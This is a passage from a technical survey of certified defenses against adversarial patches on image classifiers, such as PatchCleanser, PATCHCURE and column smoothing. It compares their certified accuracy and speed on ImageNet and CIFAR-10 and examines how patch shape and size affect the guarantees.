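Two other defenses from 2022 keep the column vote but prepare the transformer differently. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, trained theirs, called ECViT, to fill in missing parts of the image while it learns to classify. A narrow column contains too little information to reconstruct a whole photograph, so the training has three stages:

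1. Keep about 60% of the image and reconstruct all of it.
2. Keep 30% and reconstruct the surrounding 60%.
3. Keep only the narrow column and reconstruct the surrounding 30%.

The network reconstructs tokens instead of pixels, and another pretrained network supplies the correct values. The training loss adds the reconstruction error to the usual classification loss.

ECViT also divides the image into side-by-side columns and lets tokens attend only to others in the same column, so one pass can classify all the columns. Each later pass shifts the columns by one more pixel. With 37-pixel columns, 37 passes cover all 224 starting positions.

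Li, Zhang and Xie, in *ViP*, made a simpler change for their recovery method. They kept the column vote, the dropped tokens and most of the training settings of Smoothed ViT, but started from the pretrained masked autoencoder that ViP also uses for detection. With 37-pixel columns and 2% patches, the three defenses compare as follows:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
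| Smoothed ViT | 73.2% | 38.2% |
| ViP (recovery) | 75.8% | 40.4% |
| ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% |

Both changes helped, which suggests that practice at filling in missing regions makes columns easier to classify. With 19-pixel columns, Li and colleagues gained about one more point of certified accuracy by doubling the training time. Using a larger transformer, with a column at every fifth position, added almost 6 points and brought the total to 45.4%.

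### Inference times

For the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues measured how long each defense took to label a clean ImageNet image on one GPU. The last column gives the number of passes through the network.

| Model | Time per image | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defense | 12.9 ms | 1 |
| Vision transformer, no defense | 16.7 ms | 1 |
| Clipped BagNet | 12.0 ms | 1 |
| BagCert | about 14 ms | 1 |
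| PatchGuard with BagNet | 44.2 ms | 1 |
| PatchCleanser with transformer, 4 masks | 78.8 ms | at least 4 |
| PatchCleanser with transformer, 36 masks | 672.4 ms | at least 36 |
| Derandomized smoothing | 4,740 ms | 224 |

Clipped BagNet and BagCert are about as fast as an undefended network because they need only a little arithmetic after their single pass. PatchGuard also needs one pass, so its extra 30 ms or so must come from the search for the highest-scoring windows. That extra time seems to depend on how the search is programmed, since in the later PATCHCURE tests PatchGuard took 11.5 ms and BagNet alone took 11.3 ms.

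With 36 masks, PatchCleanser took about 40 times as long as the undefended transformer. It probably made more than 40 passes per image, since a GPU can process several masked copies together. In the PATCHCURE tests, PatchCleanser used about as many operations as 68 passes per image. If those tests also used 36 masks, the second round of masking nearly doubled the work on average.

An attacker can drive the number of passes PatchCleanser makes towards its maximum of 666, which would take about 11 seconds at 16.7 ms per pass. The BagNet methods and the column vote do the same amount of computation for every image.

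Certifying a test image takes extra passes through the network with PatchCleanser and interval bounds, but not with the BagNet methods or the column vote, which reuse the scores or votes from ordinary classification.

#### How much time transformers save

The 4,740 ms for derandomized smoothing comes from a convolutional network. Smoothed ViT's measurements work out to 146 ms per image for ResNet-50, 31 ms for ViT-B and 3 ms for ViT-B using every tenth column. These times are much shorter partly because they were measured on a fast A100 GPU with large batches and exclude the time to load the images. The ratios between them are more informative. ViT-B was almost five times as fast as ResNet-50, and using a tenth of the columns made it another ten times faster.

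Dropping tokens saves less time when the copies run one after another. For PATCHCURE, Xiang and colleagues timed single images on a workstation GPU. Derandomized smoothing took 2,477 ms with ResNet-50, and Smoothed ViT took 1,577 ms with all its 37-pixel columns. Each Smoothed ViT pass therefore took about 7 ms, barely less than the 7.5 ms the undefended transformer needed for a whole image. Dropping tokens reduces the arithmetic, but a small pass probably leaves much of the GPU idle. A version of Smoothed ViT that used fewer columns took 177 ms.

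ECViT reduces the number of passes, but each pass processes about as many tokens as an undefended network does. Its total operation count was the same as Smoothed ViT's, about 921 billion per image. In batches of four, ECViT processed 2.25 images per second and Smoothed ViT 0.8, although both took about 1.6 seconds for a single image. Xiang and colleagues timed their own implementation of ECViT because its code was not public.

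ViP's listed speed is also 0.8 images per second. However, its operation count in these tests matches 224 passes over the full image, so the tested version apparently kept the erased tokens.

### PATCHCURE: running only part of the network again

PatchGuard runs the network once but restricts the receptive fields in all its layers. PatchCleanser works with unrestricted layers but runs the whole network for every mask. PATCHCURE, which Xiang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2024, runs early layers with small receptive fields once on the whole image. It then applies double masking to the features they produce, so only the later, unrestricted layers have to run again for each mask.

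The proof is the same as PatchCleanser's, except that the masks must hide every feature the patch can corrupt. The restriction on the early layers keeps the number of these features small.

The main version uses ViT-B, which has 12 attention layers. In the early layers, tokens attend only to others in the same group. One option is to group the tokens into seven vertical strips, each two tokens wide. A 32×32 patch can overlap two neighbouring strips, so each mask has to hide two neighbouring strips, and six masks cover all the pairs.

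The table shows the ImageNet results with these strips and 2% patches. The undefended transformer had 83.7% accuracy and processed 191.7 images per second.

| Layers that run only once | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| 10 | 79.8% | 46.2% | 77.2 |
| 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
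| 3 | 82.1% | 47.8% | 23.9 |
| 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |

When all 12 layers run only once, each mask requires only an average over the features and a final linear classifier, so the defense is almost as fast as the undefended network. Rerunning one layer for each mask reduces the speed by more than 40% and adds 1.7 points of certified accuracy. The operation counts imply that the repeated layers run about eight times per image on average, six in the first round and the rest when the masks disagree.

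There is little reason to repeat more than six layers with these strips, because repeating all 12 adds only 0.3 points of certified accuracy and lowers the speed from 34.4 to 19.7 images per second.

#### The shape of the groups

Certified accuracy depends more on the shape of the token groups than on where the defender splits the network. Smaller groups allow smaller masks but require more of them. The mask counts and hidden shares below follow from the overlap formula for a 32×32 patch.

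| Token groups | Masks | Hidden by one mask | Certified, all layers run once | Certified, all layers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips two tokens wide | 6 | 29% | 44.2% | 47.8% |
| Strips one token wide | 12 | 21% | 47.1% | 53.8% |
| Blocks of 2×2 tokens | 36 | 8% | 46.8% | 61.6% |

With 2×2 blocks and all layers repeated, PATCHCURE is essentially PatchCleanser. It processes 2.0 images per second, compared with PatchCleanser's 2.1. PatchCleanser certified 61.1% in these tests; the original paper's 62.1% came from a network pretrained on more data. When all layers run once, the blocks lose their advantage. Each early feature then depends on only a 32×32 square, and clean accuracy falls to 71.3%.

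Strips are not always a good compromise. With narrow strips and all layers repeated, PATCHCURE certified 53.8% of images at 8.3 images per second. PatchCleanser with fewer masks certified more images and ran faster, at 55.1% and 12.5 images per second. The benefit of PATCHCURE is at higher speeds, which PatchCleanser cannot reach.

#### Comparison with PatchGuard

At full speed, PATCHCURE and PatchGuard both run a restricted network once and differ mainly in the aggregation rule. Xiang and colleagues also ran PatchGuard on the same restricted transformers:

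| Token groups | PatchGuard, certified | PATCHCURE, certified | PatchGuard, images per second | PATCHCURE, images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips two tokens wide | 23.1% | 44.2% | 193.4 | 189.9 |
| Strips one token wide | 29.9% | 47.1% | 188.7 | 182.0 |
| Blocks of 2×2 tokens | 33.0% | 46.8% | 164.7 | 158.1 |

Double masking certified 14 to 21 points more at nearly the same speed, so it accounts for most of PATCHCURE's advantage over the original PatchGuard, which certified 26.0%. The transformer mainly improves clean accuracy.

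With the 17-pixel BagNet, PatchGuard certified 27.6% of images. PATCHCURE certified either 44.1% or 42.2%, as the paper's tables disagree. Double masking caused a larger slowdown here, from 181 to 115 images per second. BagNet's finer grid of features probably requires many more masks.

Extra computation can also go toward a larger network. ViT-Large, with all 24 layers run once, reached 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy at 58 images per second. ViT-B with nine layers run once was about as fast and within roughly one percentage point on both accuracies, but used less than half the memory.

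On CIFAR-10, the methods differ more in speed and certified accuracy. Against patches covering 2% of the enlarged images, the fastest strip version reached 67.6% certified accuracy at 190 images per second, while PatchCleanser reached 86.5% at 3.8 images per second.

#### Faster detection

The same split works for certified detection, which needs only one round of masks. PATCHCURE certified 64.7% of ImageNet images at 197 images per second, using two-token strips and running all layers once. Minority Reports certified 74.3% with an unrestricted transformer, but at 2.5 images per second.

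Li and colleagues sped up ViP's detector by using masks as tall as the image. The detector then only has to move the mask horizontally, which reduced the time per image from 0.92 to 0.11 seconds. Taller masks hide more of the image, so certified accuracy against 32×32 patches fell from 74.6% to 70.6%.

### Estimating an unknown patch size

PatchCleanser and PATCHCURE need an upper bound on the patch size to choose their masks. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, tried to estimate the size from the attacked image. They assume that the patch covers at most a quarter of the image, so their search starts with masks at least that large and works as follows:

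1. Apply double masking and look for a mask whose label stays the same whichever second mask the defender adds.
2. If there is one, make the masks smaller and repeat the test.
3. If there is none, stop and use the previous mask size as the estimate.

An existing defense such as PatchCleanser then uses the estimate as the patch size. The search is fairly quick. On CIFAR-10 with a transformer, it took 0.92 seconds when the masks shrank by one pixel at a time and 0.43 seconds when they shrank by seven.

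The estimates of patch size were usually much too large. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues placed neighbouring masks 40 pixels apart, so a mask must be 39 pixels wider than the patch to guarantee covering it. For 50-pixel patches, the average estimate was 85 pixels, and certified accuracy fell from 53.2% with the true size to 31.9%. For 30-pixel patches, the average estimate was 51 pixels, and certified accuracy fell by less than 5 points. Clean accuracy fell by at most 4 points in the ImageNet tests. The CIFAR-10 transformer results are of little use for judging accuracy, since the model's clean accuracy was only 10% to 13%, close to guessing among ten classes.

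A more serious problem is that the method assumes the patch fools the classifier whenever any of its pixels is visible. Yang and colleagues treat such a patch as the strongest possible attack, but its size is also easier to estimate. An attacker could design a patch that works only when its centre is visible. A mask smaller than the patch could then hide the centre and restore the correct label, so the search would continue to smaller masks and underestimate the size. PatchCleanser's masks might then be too small to cover the patch, in which case its proof would not apply.

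## Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 since 2020

Certified recovery on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the pixels rose from 14% of images with derandomized smoothing in 2020 to 62% with PatchCleanser in 2021. Later work has added only one to three percentage points.

The table covers 2% patches on ImageNet and 5×5 patches (2.4% of the pixels) on CIFAR-10. It leaves out detection defenses, which can score above 80% because their guarantee is weaker, and CertMask, for which Lyu and colleagues did not prove recovery.

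| Defense | Year | Network | ImageNet clean | ImageNet certified | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2020 | Small convolutional network | – | – | 47.8% | 30.8% |
| Clipped BagNet | 2020 | BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 84.2% | 9.3% |
| Derandomized smoothing | 2020 | ResNet | 44.4% | 14.0% | 83.9% | 56.2% |
| PatchGuard on smoothing | 2020 | ResNet | 43.6% | 15.7% | 84.6% | 57.7% |
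| PatchGuard on BagNet | 2020 | BagNet | 54.6% | 26.0% | 83.9% | 47.3% |
| BagCert | 2021 | Modified BagNet | 45.3% | 22.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 2021 | ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% | 97.8% | 78.8% |
| PatchCleanser | 2021 | ViT | 83.9% | 62.1% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| Smoothed ViT | 2021 | ViT | 73.2% | 38.2% | 90.8% | 67.6% |
| ViP (recovery) | 2022 | ViT | 75.8% | 40.4% | – | – |
| ECViT | 2022 | ViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | – | – |
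| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout | 2023 | ResNet | 80.9% | 58.9% | 97.5% | 84.3% |
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout | 2023 | ViT | 82.0% | 63.1% | 98.8% | 92.0% |
| CrossCert | 2024 | ViT | 81.8% | 57.8% | 98.7% | 88.7% |
| PATCHCURE | 2023 | Restricted ViT | 81.4% | 53.4% | 98.2% | 80.9% (2% patch) |
| MRCert | 2026 | Restricted ViT | 81.3% | 39.5% | 97.6% | 67.4% (2% patch) |

Xiang and colleagues collected the figures in the first eight rows for their PatchCleanser paper. The CIFAR-10 results for Smoothed ViT and both Greedy Cutout rows come from Saha and colleagues. The last two rows come from the MRCert experiments by Zhou and colleagues.

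On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser with a transformer certified more images than any earlier defense in the table classified correctly without an attack.

The defenses also differ in how quickly certified accuracy falls as the patch grows:

| Defense | ImageNet, 1% | ImageNet, 2% | ImageNet, 3% | CIFAR-10, 0.4% | CIFAR-10, 2.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | – | – | – | 51.9% | 30.8% |
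| Clipped BagNet | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% | 44.2% | 9.3% |
| Derandomized smoothing | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% | 68.9% | 56.2% |
| PatchGuard on BagNet | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% | 63.8% | 47.3% |
| BagCert | 27.8% | 22.7% | 18.0% | 72.9% | 60.0% |
| Smoothed ViT | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 78.1% | 67.6% |
| PatchCleanser, ViT | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% | 94.3% | 89.1% |
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout, ViT | 65.6% | 63.1% | 62.3% | 95.3% | 92.0% |

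Clipped BagNet loses about three quarters of its certificates when the patch grows from 1% to 3% of the image. By the overlap formula, the larger patch affects 49 features instead of 25, which nearly doubles the lead the true class needs. PatchCleanser loses only about a ninth of its certificates. Its masks must be wider than the patch, but they grow only from 55 to 69 pixels while the patch grows from 22 to 39.

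### Better tests for the same network

A new defense usually changes both the network and the certificate. Comparing defenses that share a network gives some idea of how much each change contributes.

PatchGuard and derandomized smoothing can use the same column network. Replacing the vote count with robust masking raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by 2.0, 1.7 and 1.3 points for 1%, 2% and 3% patches. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 0.3 points for the smaller patch and 1.5 for the larger. The 1.5-point gain is doubtful because it depends on a figure of 56.2% for smoothing, while Levine and Feizi themselves reported 57.6%, almost the same as the 57.7% with robust masking.

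BagCert allows a stricter comparison because Metzen and Yatsura applied two certification tests to the same scores. Checking each patch location separately gave a certified accuracy on ImageNet four percentage points higher than assuming the worst case everywhere.

Robust masking helped much more when it replaced the clipping in Clipped BagNet. PatchGuard and Clipped BagNet both use BagNet, but PatchGuard also trains it with a mask. Judging by the results without that training, robust masking accounts for about 22 of the 38 points of certified accuracy gained on CIFAR-10, but only 6 of the 19 gained on ImageNet. This split assumes that the effects of the two changes add up, although mask training might have helped Clipped BagNet too. Even without mask training, clean accuracy on ImageNet was about five points higher with robust masking than with clipping, so removing a window seems to do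 less harm than limiting every score to a narrow range.

### Why double masking certifies more than robust masking

In the PATCHCURE tests by Xiang and colleagues, double masking certified 14 to 21 points more ImageNet images than robust masking on the same restricted transformers. Part of the reason is visible in the two tests. Suppose both methods add up the same local scores, with negative scores set to zero, and use the same windows. Let W be the window that the patch corrupts. PatchGuard requires

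true-class evidence outside W and W* > wrong-class evidence outside W,

where W* is the remaining window with the most evidence for the true class. Double masking requires, for every second window V,

true-class evidence outside W and V > wrong-class evidence outside W and V.

No V removes more true-class evidence than W* does, and removing V can only lower the wrong class's total. So every image that passes PatchGuard's test also passes the double-masking test.

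The reverse is not true. Suppose four cells score 6, 2, 2 and 2 for "dog" and 5, 0, 0 and 0 for "wolf", and the patch covers one cell. If two masks hide the first cell and one other, "dog" leads 4 to 0. If they hide two of the other cells, it leads 8 to 5. "Dog" also wins when both masks hide the same cell, so double masking certifies the image.

PatchGuard does not certify it. If the patch covers the second cell, "dog" loses the 2 points there, and the defender then removes the face as its strongest window, which leaves 4. The bound for "wolf" is still 5 because it includes the face. An attacker can reach this bound by giving "wolf" a score of 5 in the second cell. The defender removes one of the two 5s, and "wolf" wins 5 to 4. Double masking avoids the problem because each mask hides the same region for every class.

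### PatchCleanser against a column vote

Smoothed ViT and PatchCleanser can both use a ViT-B, and there are results for both methods with a 50-layer ResNet. For 2% patches on ImageNet, their certified accuracies are:

| Network | Vote over 37-pixel columns | Double masking of the image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | about 27% | 53.0% |
| ViT-B | 38.2% | 62.1% |

Replacing the vote with double masking adds about 25 points with either network, while replacing the ResNet with the transformer adds about 10 with either certificate. So the certificate seems to matter more than the network here.

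The ResNet row probably exaggerates the effect of the certificate a little. Without a defense, PatchCleanser's ResNet had 82.3% accuracy and the ResNet-50 in the PatchGuard experiments had 76.1%. The ResNet used for column voting was probably closer to the weaker network. The two transformers also differed in their pretraining (earlier training on other images that sets a network's starting weights), but pretraining on less data lowered PatchCleanser's result by only about a point in the PATCHCURE tests.

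Most of the 25-point gap probably comes from how much of the image the classifier sees. A 37-pixel column shows about 17% of the image, while at least 84% stays visible under two of PatchCleanser's masks. PatchCleanser needs the right label on all 666 masked copies, whereas the column vote can tolerate many wrong labels. But with a well-trained classifier, this stricter requirement seems to lower certified accuracy less than having to classify 224 narrow columns.

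Zhou and colleagues ran a more direct comparison for MRCert, using the same restricted transformer for a column vote and for PATCHCURE. On ImageNet, the column vote certified 41.2% of images against 32×32 patches, and PATCHCURE certified 53.4%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 68.6% and 80.9%. PATCHCURE led by only about 12 points on both datasets.

The shape of the masks may explain the smaller lead. The 53.4% is close to the 53.8% that PATCHCURE reached with narrow strips in its original tests, where it reached 61.6% with square blocks.

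### Why BagNet does better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10

Among the early defenses, PatchGuard with BagNet certified almost twice as many ImageNet images as derandomized smoothing, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nine percentage points lower. The number of classes does not explain this difference, because PatchGuard with BagNet also had higher certified accuracy on ImageNette (86.7% against 79.1%), which has ten classes like CIFAR-10.

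Xiang and colleagues blame the low resolution of CIFAR-10. Even after they enlarged the images for BagNet, a 17-pixel receptive field is less than three original pixels wide, so each feature depends on the equivalent of about eight original pixels, compared with 128 in a column four pixels wide. On ImageNet, a receptive field of the same size contains 289 pixels and can show fur, feathers or part of a wheel.

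Yet the two defenses have the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 83.9%, so BagNet's features contain enough information when it can use all of them. But a few high-scoring features outweigh many wrong ones, so an attacker who covers those few can remove much of the evidence for the true class.

An undefended BagNet misclassified 14.6% of CIFAR-10 images without a mask. When each of its 6×6 windows was masked in turn, it misclassified 27.0% of images under at least one mask. On ImageNette, the share rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

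BagCert also uses small receptive fields, but it certified more CIFAR-10 images than smoothing did. Its 7×7 fields cover 49 original pixels because Metzen and Yatsura did not enlarge the images. Its scores are limited to 0 or 1, so the network must learn to spread evidence over many cells. The results do not separate these two advantages from the effect of training for the certificate.

PatchGuard with BagNet initially led on ImageNet, but voting with a ResNet-50 over 37-pixel columns slightly overtook it, and transformers then raised the certified accuracy of voting much further. The original comparison may therefore have reflected a poor choice of column width more than any basic weakness of voting.

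### Mask-tolerant training and the results since

The highest certified accuracies in the table come from a change in training. Saha and colleagues kept PatchCleanser's certificate but trained the classifier on masks that made it misclassify images. They also reran PatchCleanser with its usual random masks, so their results show the effect of the training more reliably than a comparison across papers would. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network.

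| Network | ImageNet 2%, random masks | ImageNet 2%, Greedy Cutout | CIFAR-10 2.4%, random masks | CIFAR-10 2.4%, Greedy Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 54.3% | 58.9% | 77.8% | 84.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 58.3% | 61.8% | 82.8% | 87.3% |
| ViT | 61.2% | 63.1% | 87.9% | 92.0% |

The training helped the ResNet most and narrowed the transformer's lead on both datasets. It lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 0.3 points for the ResNet and by about one point for the other two networks.

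The improvement depended on searching for harmful masks. When Saha and colleagues instead drew masks at random from the sets used for certification, the transformer's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 60.5%, slightly lower than with ordinary random masks. Hiding the region that most influenced the predicted class, as measured by Grad-CAM, gave the ResNet a certified accuracy of 51.1% for 3% patches, compared with 50.9% for ordinary random masks and 56.6% for Greedy Cutout.

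The version in the table searches with masks of two sizes. It finds the most harmful of nine 100-pixel masks, then tries only the four 69-pixel masks that together cover the same area. Doing this twice takes 26 passes per training image, compared with 71 for the plain greedy search. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet certified 84.3% of images when trained with the fast search, slightly less than the 85.1% with the full search.

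The gain depends on patch size because both mask sizes suit 3% patches. For the transformer on ImageNet, the gain was 0.4 points for 1% patches, 1.9 for 2% and 4.2 for 3%. The higher figure of 64.9% on Xiang's leaderboard may come from using masks sized for 2% patches.

These 2023 results still appear to be the best for certified recovery at the end of 2026. *PatchDEMUX* called PatchCleanser the state of the art for single-label images in May 2025, and Saxena and colleagues were still building on it in November 2026. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training like Saha and colleagues' could improve MRCert, but they did not try this.

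### What makes the figures hard to compare

Differences of one or two points in the main table are often not real, though differences of 20 points or more probably are. PatchCleanser with a transformer certified 62.1% of ImageNet images in the original paper, 61.2% when Saha and colleagues reran it, and 61.1% in the PATCHCURE tests. Greedy Cutout's lead over PatchCleanser for 2% patches is 1.9 points when measured against the rerun by Saha and colleagues and 1.0 when measured against the original result.

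Derandomized smoothing used 299×299-pixel ImageNet images, while most other defenses used 224×224. The patch covers the same share of the image at both sizes, but the larger images have nearly 1.8 times as many pixels, which if anything should have helped derandomized smoothing.

PatchCleanser enlarges CIFAR-10 images to 224×224, whereas derandomized smoothing and BagCert work on the original 32×32 pixels. Enlarging the images lets the defender use networks built for ImageNet, though it adds no information.

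Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images slightly changes PatchCleanser's guarantee. The experiments use bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel from a 4×4 block of original pixels. A 5×5 patch on the original image can therefore affect a square about 55 pixels wide in the enlarged image, but the masks for this setting allow for a patch only about 35 pixels wide. PatchCleanser's CIFAR-10 figures therefore apply to patches added after enlargement, while those for smoothing and BagCert apply to patches on the original image.

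PatchCleanser used CIFAR-10 networks pretrained on ImageNet, while Metzen and Yatsura trained BagCert on CIFAR-10 alone. This probably explains much of the difference in clean accuracy (98.7% against 86.0%), and therefore some of the 29-point difference in certified accuracy. Pretraining alone is not enough, however, since the BagNet that PatchGuard used on CIFAR-10 also started from ImageNet weights.

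**Test subsets.** The main PatchCleanser results cover all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, but some of the additional experiments use far fewer. The same defense with 2% patches scored 62.2% on 5,000 random images, 63.6% on 1,000 and 63.2% on 500. If a is the certified accuracy and n the number of images, the standard error is

√(a(1 − a)/n).

The standard error of a measured accuracy of 62% is about 0.2 points with 50,000 images and 2.2 points with 500. A two-point difference between small tests could easily be due to chance.

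PatchCleanser and PatchGuard choose their masks for a known patch size, and interval bounds use a network trained separately for each size. Smoothing and BagCert can use one model for every size, so their clean accuracy doesn't change with patch size. A defender who has to allow for larger patches can certify fewer images. On CIFAR-10, PatchGuard with BagNet certified 47.3% of images against 5×5 patches when its windows were sized for them, but 41.7% when the windows were large enough for 8×8 patches.

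Papers can report different results for a defense with an adjustable trade-off if they use different settings. Saha and colleagues list Smoothed ViT's clean accuracy on ImageNet as 73.2%, while Zhou and colleagues list it as 69.3%, because they quote results for different column widths.

Chiang and colleagues reported 30.3% certified accuracy for interval bounds against 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, and Metzen and Yatsura quote the same number. The PatchGuard and PatchCleanser papers and Saha and colleagues give 30.8%. All of them give 47.8% for clean accuracy, and none explains the difference in certified accuracy.

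BagCert's certified accuracy on ImageNet is 22.9% in its own paper and 22.7% in the PatchCleanser comparison. BagCert's code was not available, so Xiang and colleagues got the 22.7% figure privately from the BagCert team and could not rerun the defense or test it on ImageNette.

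## Patches of other shapes, sizes and numbers

The standard benchmark uses one small square patch, but an attacker with a printer can just as easily make a long strip, a larger sticker or several stickers. Some certificates can still be obtained for these patches, with moderate losses, while others cannot.

### Strips and other rectangles

Column smoothing is the most sensitive to shape because its proof depends only on the patch's width. Levine and Feizi calculate that a patch m pixels wide overlaps m + s − 1 columns of width s, whatever its height. The number of ablated blocks or BagCert cells that a patch affects depends on both its width and its height. The table compares three 25-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, using four-pixel columns, 12×12 blocks and 7×7 receptive fields. The block and cell counts come from applying the overlap formula in each direction.

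| Patch, width × height | Columns spoiled, of 32 | Blocks spoiled, of 1,024 | BagCert cells spoiled, of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 8 | 256 | 121 |
| 25×1 | 28 | 384 | 217 |
| 1×25 | 4 | 384 | 217 |

In a column vote, an image can be certified only if the winning class leads by at least twice the number of spoiled columns. The horizontal strip would require a lead of 56 votes, but there are only 32 columns, so no image can be certified. Even a strip 14 pixels wide and one pixel high rules out every certificate. On ImageNet with 19-pixel columns, a strip 95 pixels wide and one pixel high has the same effect, though it covers less than 0.2% of the image.

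A defense that keeps columns of the image handles a vertical strip more easily than a square of the same area. Its certificate against a 5×5 patch covers every patch up to five pixels wide, even one that runs the full height of a 32-pixel-high image and contains 160 pixels. Keeping rows instead gives the same protection against horizontal strips, but neither certificate covers an attacker who can choose the strip's orientation.

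Block smoothing is much less sensitive to patch shape than column smoothing. Either strip raises the required lead from 512 to 768 of the 1,024 votes, which is difficult but possible to reach. Metzen and Yatsura therefore chose block smoothing as their main comparison for BagCert, although it is much slower than column smoothing.

"Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers" also measured the effect of shape on CIFAR-10, using 24-pixel patches of different proportions. A single BagCert model, without retraining, certified at least 40% of images at every aspect ratio, compared with 60% for the 5×5 square. Column smoothing certified close to 0% of images for 24×1 and 12×2 patches. With four-pixel columns, the 12×2 patch touches 15 columns, so the winning class needs a lead of at least 30 votes out of 32.

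Metzen and Yatsura conclude that column smoothing and PatchGuard's column version are not general patch defenses, because attackers have no reason to restrict themselves to squares. The objection is fair with respect to the guarantee, and it also applies to later defenses that vote over columns, such as Smoothed ViT and ECViT. However, an attack can still fail when the certificate is lost. A strip one pixel high changes only 4 of the 128 pixels in a column four pixels wide, so many columns might keep their labels.

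PatchGuard with BagNet is less sensitive to shape. Xiang and colleagues tested it on nine shapes covering 4.2% to 4.6% of the image, from 16×144 to 144×16. Certified accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 11.7% to 15.3%, with 14.2% for the square. The differences are small because, by the window formula, the 48×48 square can corrupt 64 features, the longest rectangles 80, and the other shapes between 63 and 66.

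In these tests, the defender knows the patch's shape and sets the window size to match. An attacker who can choose the shape is stronger, because an image is then safe only if it passes the check for every shape. BagCert's 40% is for one aspect ratio at a time, so the share of images that pass at every ratio may be lower.

### One mask set for every rectangle

PatchCleanser can certify an image against all rectangles up to a given area at once. Xiang and colleagues allowed any rectangle of up to 502 pixels, or 1% of a 224×224 image. There are thousands of such shapes, but each fits inside at least one of these six, written as height × width:

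5×224, 12×83, 23×38, 39×20, 84×12, 224×5.

For example, a patch at most 5 pixels high fits inside the first. A patch 6 to 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide (502/6, rounded down), so it fits inside the second. The same argument works for the rest.

The defender builds a covering mask set for each of the six rectangles, combines the sets and runs double masking as usual. The proof does not change, because at least one mask in the combined set hides the whole patch.

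The table shows certified accuracy on 500 random images from each dataset. It also includes a test with two patches.

| What the attacker may use | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% square | 68.2% | 96.6% | 92.6% |
| Any one rectangle up to 1% | 49.8% | 91.8% | 82.6% |
| One 2% square | 63.2% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Two 1% squares | 45.8% | 89.2% | 76.6% |

Allowing any rectangle lowers the ImageNet result by 18 points, probably because the long shapes need large masks. With the usual six positions along each axis, the masks for the full-width rectangle are 41 pixels high, and two of them can hide 37% of the image, compared with at most 12% for two masks for the 1% square. The combined set would have 156 masks, and a certificate would require 12,246 masked copies instead of 666.

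Even so, the 49.8% is well above the 32.3% that PatchGuard certified against a 1% square alone. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was slightly higher with the combined set (85.4% compared with 84.2%). Xiang and colleagues suggest that a wrong dissenting label is less likely to survive the second round when more masks test it.

### Shapes that training did not include

Interval bounds can certify a trained network against any patch shape. Chiang and colleagues trained networks only on square patches, then certified them against other shapes:

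| Dataset and patch area | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 16 pixels | 69.4% | 55.4% | 46.7% | 68.1% | 70.2% |
| MNIST, 25 pixels | 59.7% | 50.9% | 32.4% | 53.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 pixels | 36.9% | 29.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 25 pixels | 30.3% | 25.1% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 30.7% |

The rectangle column gives the worst result among several rectangles, some of which had slightly more pixels than the square.

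The paper summarizes the losses as at most 5 points in most MNIST cases and at most 6 on CIFAR-10, but the loss is almost 8 points for the 16-pixel rectangle on CIFAR-10 and 27 points for the 25-pixel line on MNIST. That line spans nearly the whole 28-pixel image, so it may be able to cross or imitate the strokes of a digit.

On CIFAR-10, however, the 25-pixel line lowers accuracy by only 1.3 points, although the network was not trained on lines. Despite their low accuracy on squares, interval bounds may therefore be the better choice against the horizontal strip, for which column smoothing provides no certificates.

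### Larger patches

Xiang and colleagues also tested PatchCleanser on ImageNet with much larger square patches, keeping the number of masks at 36. It certified 46.1% of images against 64×64 patches, which cover 8% of the image. Against 112×112 patches, which cover a quarter of the image, it certified 20.5%, with clean accuracy above 80%. At that patch size, the mask formulas imply that two masks can hide up to 65% of the image. At 192×192, clean accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of random guessing.

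Derandomized smoothing and Clipped BagNet certified no images once the patch was 96 pixels wide. At derandomized smoothing's resolution of 299×299, the patch is about 128 pixels wide and can change 152 of the 299 column votes, so even a unanimous vote is not enough. Clipped BagNet could in principle still certify an image at this size, but its test is very hard to pass. With 17-pixel receptive fields, the patch can corrupt 196 of the 676 features, and the other 480 must give the true class a lead of more than 392, an average of over 0.8 per feature when the largest possible difference is 2.

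### Wrong estimates of the patch size

PatchCleanser and PatchGuard need an estimate of the patch size before they label an image, and changing the estimate can change the label. With column smoothing or BagCert, the defender can compute certificates for several patch sizes afterwards from the same votes or scores.

For example, suppose 25 of the 32 columns vote for "dog" and 7 for "cat", a lead of 18. The lead must be at least 2(m + 3) for an m×m patch, so the certificate covers patches up to 6×6, or up to 5×5 if "dog" would lose a tie. Interval bounds can also certify a trained network for a new patch size.

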